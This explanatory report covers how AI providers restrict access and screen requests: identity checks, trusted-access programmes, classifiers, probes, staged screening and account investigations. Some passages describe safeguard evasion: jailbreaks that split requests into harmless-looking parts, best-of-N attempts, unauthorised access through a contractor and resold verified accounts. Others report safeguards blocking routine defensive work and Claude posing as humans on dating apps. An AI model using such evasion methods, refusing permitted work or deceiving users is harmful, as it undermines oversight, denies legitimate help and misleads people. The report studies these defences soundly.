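Anthropic gives two main reasons for its ownership rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where the companies operate or what their staff prefer. Such companies could also train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with American and allied firms. The legal argument explains why the rule depends on who owns a company rather than on the individual user. The competition argument is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of the firms the rule protects.

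In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the November version of Anthropic's regional rules was identical to the May version. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the revised policy on 8 October, describes most of the changes as clarifications. The rules in force since 12 November therefore mostly restate existing ones.

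| Customer | May it use Claude? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen in Paris who works for a French company | Yes, because the published rules don't mention citizenship |
| A French citizen visiting Moscow | Not while there |
| The Paris office of a company registered in Beijing | No, whatever the citizenship of its staff |
| A Singapore company in which a Chinese group holds 60% | No |
| A Singapore company in which a Chinese group holds 40% | Yes, unless the group controls it in some other way |

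According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), the restrictions cover the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code, the API, and access through cloud platforms and resellers. A company therefore doesn't become eligible by buying from Amazon instead of Anthropic.

Enforcing these rules is harder than it looks from the table. Company registers list the formal owners, who may be acting for someone else. Meduza interprets the rules as also excluding employees of barred companies who sign up as individuals, but someone opening a private account doesn't normally have to name an employer.

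Anthropic also loses money when it enforces its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's share-offering documents for the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking either its usage policies or its commercial terms, so it indicates that many paying customers passed the earlier checks and then broke the rules, but not how much revenue came from unsupported regions. Kommersant reports that Anthropic linked its stricter approach to the share offering and to a need to stop earning revenue from customers who violate the regional rules.

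### Identity documents

Anthropic began introducing identity checks for some users in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can also lead to an identity check.

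The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check and rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and student cards. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that the new terms on identity checks in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business subscriptions.

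These checks make it harder for a banned person to return under an invented name, but they can't show who uses the account afterwards. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that sellers in Russia verify Claude accounts with the documents of citizens of other former Soviet countries. Life.ru is a tabloid and cites a Telegram channel, so the report is weak evidence of how common the trade is. The method is plausible, though, because a real person with a real passport can pass the check on someone else's behalf.

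### Complaints from Russian passport holders

On 1 October 2026, Claude users in Russia began reporting that Anthropic had blocked their accounts. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions a senior manager at the Russian technology company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. The blocks were consistent with the published rules, because Russia is an unsupported country.

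Later that month, Russians living in supported countries made similar complaints. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described people who said they lost access immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and Anthropic had taken his subscription payment two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Some Chinese citizens also said their accounts were closed, while others passed the check with Chinese passports and kept their accounts.

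Anthropic's published rules don't exclude anyone because of their citizenship, and the company has not confirmed that nationality caused the closures. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that it did. The users may have connected from Russia in the past, or worked for companies the rules exclude. Anthropic may also have treated a Russian passport as evidence that its holder lived in Russia. That would fit Meduza's observation that the closures affected people abroad who had no residence permit in another country.

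Public complaints can't settle the question, because people who lose an account are much more likely to post about it than people who pass the check. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 Russians living abroad, social media might look much the same whether it had closed 50 accounts or 900. The company had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

If nationality was the reason, the policy would be hard to defend on the grounds Anthropic gave for its ownership rule. A Russian company has to obey Russian law wherever its offices are, but a Russian programmer working for a New Zealand firm is not in the same position. A government can still pressure citizens abroad, particularly through relatives at home, which is a reason for care with sensitive capabilities but a weak reason to close ordinary accounts.

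The US government has already restricted access by nationality once. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a directive in June required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers. A provider that doesn't know its users' citizenship has little choice but to do this, and the law firm advises companies to consider whether they need a way to find it out. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want identity checks so that it could offer the models again. Anthropic had introduced the checks two months before the directive, so this can't be why they began, though it may have been a reason to extend them.

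### Anonymity and appeals

An identity check also reduces the user's privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason not to attach a legal name to a question. Anthropic says it needs to know who is using a powerful technology if it is to prevent abuse and meet its legal duties. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also points to growing abuse by cybercriminals and to new regulation.

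Persona stores the images, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. But Anthropic can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them if it receives a valid legal demand. Users are therefore partly protected against casual misuse of their documents, but they are no longer anonymous to the provider.

Anthropic's age checks reveal much less. Its Claude app is for adults only, and new users must confirm that they are at least 18. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company looks for signs that a user is younger and disables the account if it finds them. The user can get the account back by passing a check with another company, Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie, inspects an identity document or uses its own digital ID app. After the check, Yoti deletes the images and personal data and tells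 Anthropic only whether the user passed.

An age check only needs to return a pass or fail, because the provider doesn't need to know which adult is using the model. To recognise a banned user who returns, the provider needs some lasting link between the person and the old account. Estimating age from a selfie will sometimes pass a 17-year-old or fail a young-looking adult, though the adult can then prove their age with a document.

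The ban on minors covers the Claude app but not every product built on the model. Anthropic's usage policy has additional guidelines for products that serve minors, so a child may still use Claude through another company's educational software. That company then has to deal with the child's age.

An honest user who fails one of these checks needs a way to correct the mistake. Anthropic has an appeal form, which its safeguards staff review. But the letter one user in Georgia published said only that automated systems had found many signals of a violation and that staff had confirmed them. It didn't name the rule the user had supposedly broken. Meduza also describes a user who appealed without success and could do nothing with the account except export its data. Other users told EconoTimes that support pages repeatedly redirected them and that they couldn't change the type of document they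 had selected.

Providers have some reason to keep some explanations vague, because a detailed account of how they detected a fraudster would help the fraudster avoid detection next time. This reason is weaker for mistakes about location. If Anthropic told the man in New Zealand that it believed he lived in Russia, he could send his visa and proof of address, while a dishonest user would learn very little from the same message.

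### Project Glasswing

The access controls described so far are meant to keep out a minority of users. Anthropic instead offered its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to users it had chosen. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, too good at hacking for public release. It wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems before other developers had similar models. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's main comparison, in which its models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working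 attacks.

The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations also joined, so the programme began with roughly 50 members. Anthropic offered the members $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 additional members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the original partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

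Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone repairs it. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and it planned to shift its support towards that work. The bottleneck persisted into the autumn. EconoTimes mentions a vulnerability ledger that on 2 November listed 5,087 entries as disclosed and 217 as fixed.

### One model under two names

Anthropic said in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The expanded programme had about 200 members, at most 0.2 per cent of that number. But Anthropic also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities to everyone. The same request to find a weakness may come from a system's owner or from someone planning to break into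 it.

A week later, Anthropic partly got round this by releasing one underlying model under two names. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version, was blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The service passed requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects, including biology, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards.

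Dividing access between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 spares Anthropic from having to judge a stranger's intentions from a single request. To block dangerous work on Fable 5, Anthropic also blocked some legitimate security work, then restored that capability in Mythos 5 for customers it had already vetted. Anthropic can apply different safeguards to different accounts because it hosts the models.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November. The restrictions on Mythos 5 now protect less than they did in June, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of the same class, is available. It came out five months after Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Users must still be vetted to use Anthropic's newest model with fewer safeguards.

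### OpenAI's programmes

Project Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic selected. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that started in February 2026, was also open to individuals. Security workers could verify their identity to use OpenAI's models with fewer interruptions, and companies could request access for whole teams. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and initially limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

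OpenAI's approach can reach an independent researcher or the volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. It also relies more on the identity check, which can confirm who applicants are but not that they will use the model for defence. OpenAI therefore kept its most permissive version for people who had passed further vetting. Anthropic has moved in the same direction and plans to expand a Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks.

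OpenAI was more cautious about individuals in biology. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to qualified organisations through a separate trusted-access programme. This makes sense because checking a passport doesn't establish whether someone has a laboratory, a legitimate research project or safety supervision. A mistake could also be harder to correct, since a software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but there may be no quick defence against a new pathogen.

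### Access through partners

A small group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises its report. The group, which met in a private chat channel about unreleased AI models, used the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors, apparently with some help from someone who worked there. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration.

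Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for attacks. But it had been using one of the world's most closely restricted models for two weeks, and Bloomberg reported that it still had access.

A provider that vets an organisation also relies on that organisation's staff, contractors and security. It may know that a request came from an approved company but not whether an approved person sent it. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that a leak of Anthropic's model Mythos was bound to happen and that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

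Arithmetic supports Lindner's point. If each organisation independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in over some period, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The 1 per cent is invented, and good security requirements could reduce the real chance. But with the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic expects to need such models, some leaks would be almost certain, so the provider would have to give each person a separate login, watch for unusual use and cut off access quickly.

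The incident shows that a small group with inside help could get in, so a state might have managed it too. It doesn't support Lindner's other conclusion, that China must already have done so. The group had only used the hosted service, so Anthropic could still end the group's access once it found the members.

### Favour to large firms

Trusted access gives established companies an advantage. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early use of Mythos Preview could help them against smaller competitors. Two others, Google and Microsoft, sell AI models of their own. Small companies had to wait, although Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit them particularly hard.

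Anthropic says it chose partners by how many people an attack on their software would harm. This favours large organisations, but many people outside them benefit too. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 weaknesses in Firefox, and everyone who updates the browser gets the repairs. Willison, who was not a partner, thought that giving trusted teams more time justified the delay.

The argument is strongest for software that many people use. It is weaker for a small hospital that runs an unusual program or has set up its network badly, because no large partner is likely to look for those weaknesses. Such organisations can get some help from Claude Security, a tool Anthropic had released by June that scans code with its public models, though these are weaker than the models the partners have. Anthropic also offered its partners' search tools to other trusted security teams on request,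 but a small hospital may not have a security team to ask for them.

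## Screening requests while the model is answering

Account checks help a provider identify its users roughly, but not predict their requests. For users without trusted access, the provider has to judge each request as it arrives, within seconds, because someone is waiting for the answer. It relies partly on the model's training to refuse certain requests and partly on separate systems that monitor the conversation.

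### Refusals trained into the model

Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by training it on examples and rewarding the right response. Users can sometimes get round these refusals with a jailbreak, a request worded to defeat the model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier versions of GPT, and the tests run without the classifiers that protect the public service, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

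An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. OpenAI runs a harder test in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if no attempt succeeds.

Trained refusals can weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the model's biological risks in the weeks before its release on 17 November. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have protected the hosted service against those requests even if nobody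 had noticed the problem. A thief who had copied the early variant's weights would have received few refusals to the same requests.

### Classifiers and probes

A safety classifier is often a smaller language model that has learned to separate restricted text from allowed text. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a set of rules it has written, which it calls a constitution. A classifier gives each text a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to intervene. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones.

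Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past both by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer every few tokens as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Human testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50 per cent more computation to run.

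A probe is a far cheaper kind of classifier that reads the model's internal activity. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

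Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. In their tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe stopped known jailbreaks almost as well as a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

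### False alarms at a billion requests a day

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous. A first classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A second check examines only the flagged requests and keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

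| Stage | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first classifier | 950 | About 5 million | About 1 in 5,300 |
| After the second check | 855 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 7 |

If the provider refused every request the first classifier flagged, it would turn away about 5 million harmless requests a day to stop 950 dangerous ones. Having people review them all would also be impractical, since at one minute per request it would take more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. About 12 reviewers could handle the requests still flagged after the second check.

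To match this result, a single classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless request in 200,000. A model large enough to come near that standard would be expensive to run on every request. With two stages, the provider runs the expensive model on only 0.5 per cent of the traffic. If the second check costs 100 times as much as the first, using both stages costs 1.5 times as much as running the first check alone, compared with 100 times as much for running the second check on every request.

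Staging also lets more dangerous requests through, because either stage can wrongly clear one. The system misses 145 of the 1,000 instead of 50. A provider can recover some of these by letting the first stage flag more requests, since a flag at that point only triggers another check. The second stage must also make different mistakes from the first. If both misread the same medical questions as dangerous, the second check will do little to help the people who ask them.

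### Two stages in practice

Anthropic's newer design first screens exchanges with a probe, then sends those it flags to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the two roughly equally. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes combining the probe with a classifier more useful.

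In a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares the new system with its predecessors, with the compute use of the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million test requests | Real traffic refused |
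|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's first published version of these classifiers added 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. If the older pair in the table added about as much, the new system adds less than 1 per cent. The improvement in false alarms is smaller than a comparison with that first version suggests. The first version refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, but the older pair in the table refused only 0.073 per cent, and the two middle systems had fewer false alarms than the newest one. The security figures are also uncertain, since the last row is based on a single serious weakness found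 in about 198,000 attempts.

At a billion requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 500,000 refusals. If only 1,000 requests were dangerous, as in the example, at least 499,000 of those refusals would be mistakes. A low refusal rate can therefore make real screening look precise even when it is much less selective than the example's second stage.

A probe should add little delay, because it works on numbers the model has just produced, and only a small share of exchanges has to wait for the second stage. OpenAI warns that its extra checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. One of these checks monitors every exchange in which Astra uses tools, which OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) comes at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI gives no figure for the delay or the compute.

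### Answer, refuse, hand over or stop

When a safeguard flags a request, the provider can refuse it, which denies help to dangerous users but also to people flagged by mistake. The provider can instead use fallback routing, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and telling users about the change. *Behold Mythos!* notes that the service could also be set to refuse.

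Fallback to a second model makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the provider can flag more requests. But the second model must not be able to give dangerous help itself, and a model may be safe enough in one subject but not in another. By September, Fable's flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, while its flagged cybersecurity requests still went to the older Opus 4.8. Another deeplearning.ai summary, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, explains that Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

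The provider can also stop the model's work, which matters most for agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The monitor on GPT-6 Astra checks for unauthorised actions, whether or not the user meant harm. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so a false alarm can interrupt an automated job when nobody is there to restart it.

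Most of these layers exist only on the provider's servers.

| Layer | Where it is | What happens if someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | They come with the model, but the user can train them away |
| Probe | A separate small set of weights that reads the model's activations | It stays behind unless the developer publishes it, and the user can leave it out |
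| Request and answer classifiers | Separate models | They stay behind unless the developer publishes them, and the user can leave them out |
| Fallback routing and stopped tasks | The provider's software | They stay behind |
| Stricter treatment of risky accounts | Partly in the weights, but it depends on the provider's records | The model may keep the stricter setting, but nobody has to turn it on |

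### Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, so making it safe for the public depended mostly on its safeguards. Anthropic set its classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they also flagged requests about building cutting-edge AI.

The biology classifier was especially broad. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its new models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, even though Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests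 to Opus 4.8.

On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent of traffic in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being flagged, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one flag. A long programming session is therefore more likely to be interrupted than a short chat, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

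Fallbacks can also be concentrated among a few groups of users even when the average rate is low. If biologists and security staff accounted for 4 per cent of sessions and triggered a fallback in all of them, the average could still be below 5 per cent. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on responding to break-ins, detecting attacks and basic forensics. These are mostly defensive tasks, and people doing them may need help urgently. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

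Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while improving the classifiers, which would have denied it to programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, though it is less comforting for people whose work falls inside the margin.

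### Narrower classifiers since the summer

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before later loosening them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software weaknesses that it should have declined to look for, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned to service on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

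Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made its biology classifier less restrictive on 7 August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

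Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 per cent figure measures only the drop in how often the classifier intervened. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but didn't give a miss rate.

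Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity rules for its next model, Fable 5.1, released in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code to expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software weaknesses. It still hands over requests to write working attacks, to test a system by breaking into it, or to search for weaknesses in compiled programs.

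The remaining safeguards measurably reduce the model's performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its public safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Since they are the same model, the safeguards probably account for much of the difference. Programmers may therefore get somewhat weaker results when part of a legitimate task resembles hacking.

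Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its current models, and Fable 5.2 still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers that act during the conversation and slower analysis afterwards. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology classifiers have worked in stages since at least 2025, starting with a fast check that only establishes whether a conversation concerns biology. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak.

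GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two GPT-6.2 models, released in November, are also rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and have the lower rating of "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

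OpenAI trained Astra to decline a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests when the service marks an account as higher risk. This spares most users from the strictest rules, but a false positive then affects a whole account rather than a single request, so an honest security researcher whose account looks suspicious may get refusals on many subjects instead of one.

Before the launch, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they could interrupt long-running agents, as well as work that had no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

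### How well the safeguards resist attack

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent harmful requests about attacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

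A thousand hours is a limited test. Ten people working full time would reach it in two and a half weeks, and a successful attack on the world's banks or power companies could be worth far more effort. The record of Anthropic's earlier staged system, which had no probes, is also a reason for caution. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

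Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a weaker model, because the model has to interpret a disguised request as well as solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly in normal use, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody may find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

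Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only reach the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It classified the Amazon finding as minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing models is the right kind of evidence because it measures what the jailbreak added to what was already possible without it.

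Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The same jailbreak can therefore become less severe over time. One that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

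Anthropic doesn't expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but it aims to make developing one take enough time and resources that it can notice the attempts and respond before anyone uses the jailbreak widely.

### What a single request cannot show

Screening works best when the wording of a request reveals the danger, but many harmful projects consist of ordinary tasks. Someone planning to defraud a company might ask in one conversation how businesses lay out their invoices, in another for a polite payment reminder, and in a third how long bank transfers take. Nothing in any one of these questions indicates fraud, and thousands of office workers ask the same things, so a classifier that checks each question separately cannot usefully flag them.

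Reading the whole conversation helps if the parts of a request appear together. The checks on Opus 5 also cover files, search results, stored memories and connected tools, so a user can't avoid them by putting the important text in an attachment. But starting a new conversation removes most of that context. OpenAI has built "safety context" to combine warning signs from several conversations. Its tests with conversations about self-harm and violence include cases where no single message reveals the user's intention.

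Dual-use questions, such as a request to find a way into a network, are hard to screen because they can come from a hired tester or a criminal. The difference is whether the network's owner has given permission, which the text doesn't reliably show, and a criminal can claim to have it.

Requests about biology are also hard to screen, because requests for help with legitimate work can look alarming, and a capable attacker will try to make a weapons project look like medicine. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

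If two people send identical requests, a classifier that reads only the text must treat them alike. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 people who ask a certain question are professionals and one is an attacker. Blocking the question stops the attacker but inconveniences the 999 professionals, while allowing it helps all 1,000, including the attacker. Better training can't improve this trade-off, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the professionals. The right choice depends on how much damage the attacker could do and whether a weaker model would be good enough for the professionals.

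Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by their likely balance of benefit and harm. It allows ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and installing security updates, and blocks requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. Other tasks fall in between because professionals perform them every day but they closely resemble a real attack. Anthropic allows many of the less risky ones and blocks the riskier ones for the public until it has better ways to limit them to people it can trust.

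The provider needs evidence from outside the request to tell a professional from an attacker. Some of it can come from vetting the user before the work begins, and more from the account's earlier requests, but only if the provider has kept them.

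## Logs, data retention and the investigation of accounts

Stored requests can reveal a harmful project that is not apparent from any single exchange. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three quarters of the people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), over 4,700 of these invented characters talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human and made users buy coins once they had used up their message quota. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play and showed neither the charges nor the deception.

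To find such an operation, the provider has to keep requests and answers for days or weeks and compare them across conversations and accounts. By then the model has usually answered the requests, but the provider can still end the activity, learn from it and sometimes warn somebody.

### Patterns and links between accounts

Some attacks stand out only because they are repeated. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A reviewer could mistake one failed attempt for a false alarm, but not 300 near-copies sent from one account in an afternoon.

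Other attackers divide their work across accounts and sessions. Anthropic found an Iranian operator using free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the project into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

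Investigators connect such accounts by what they have in common. They traced one new account, with a randomly generated email address, to internet proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. In two other cases they noticed the same commercial VPN exit. A shared VPN exit is weak evidence by itself, because a VPN gives many unrelated subscribers the same internet address. A provider that banned all of them would mostly punish people with no connection to the accounts under investigation.

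OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes initial automated screening by classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and looks at the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination or find a violation. If OpenAI bans the account, it may also ban the user's other accounts.

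### One investigation, stage by stage

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A biological case from May 2026 went through all of them.

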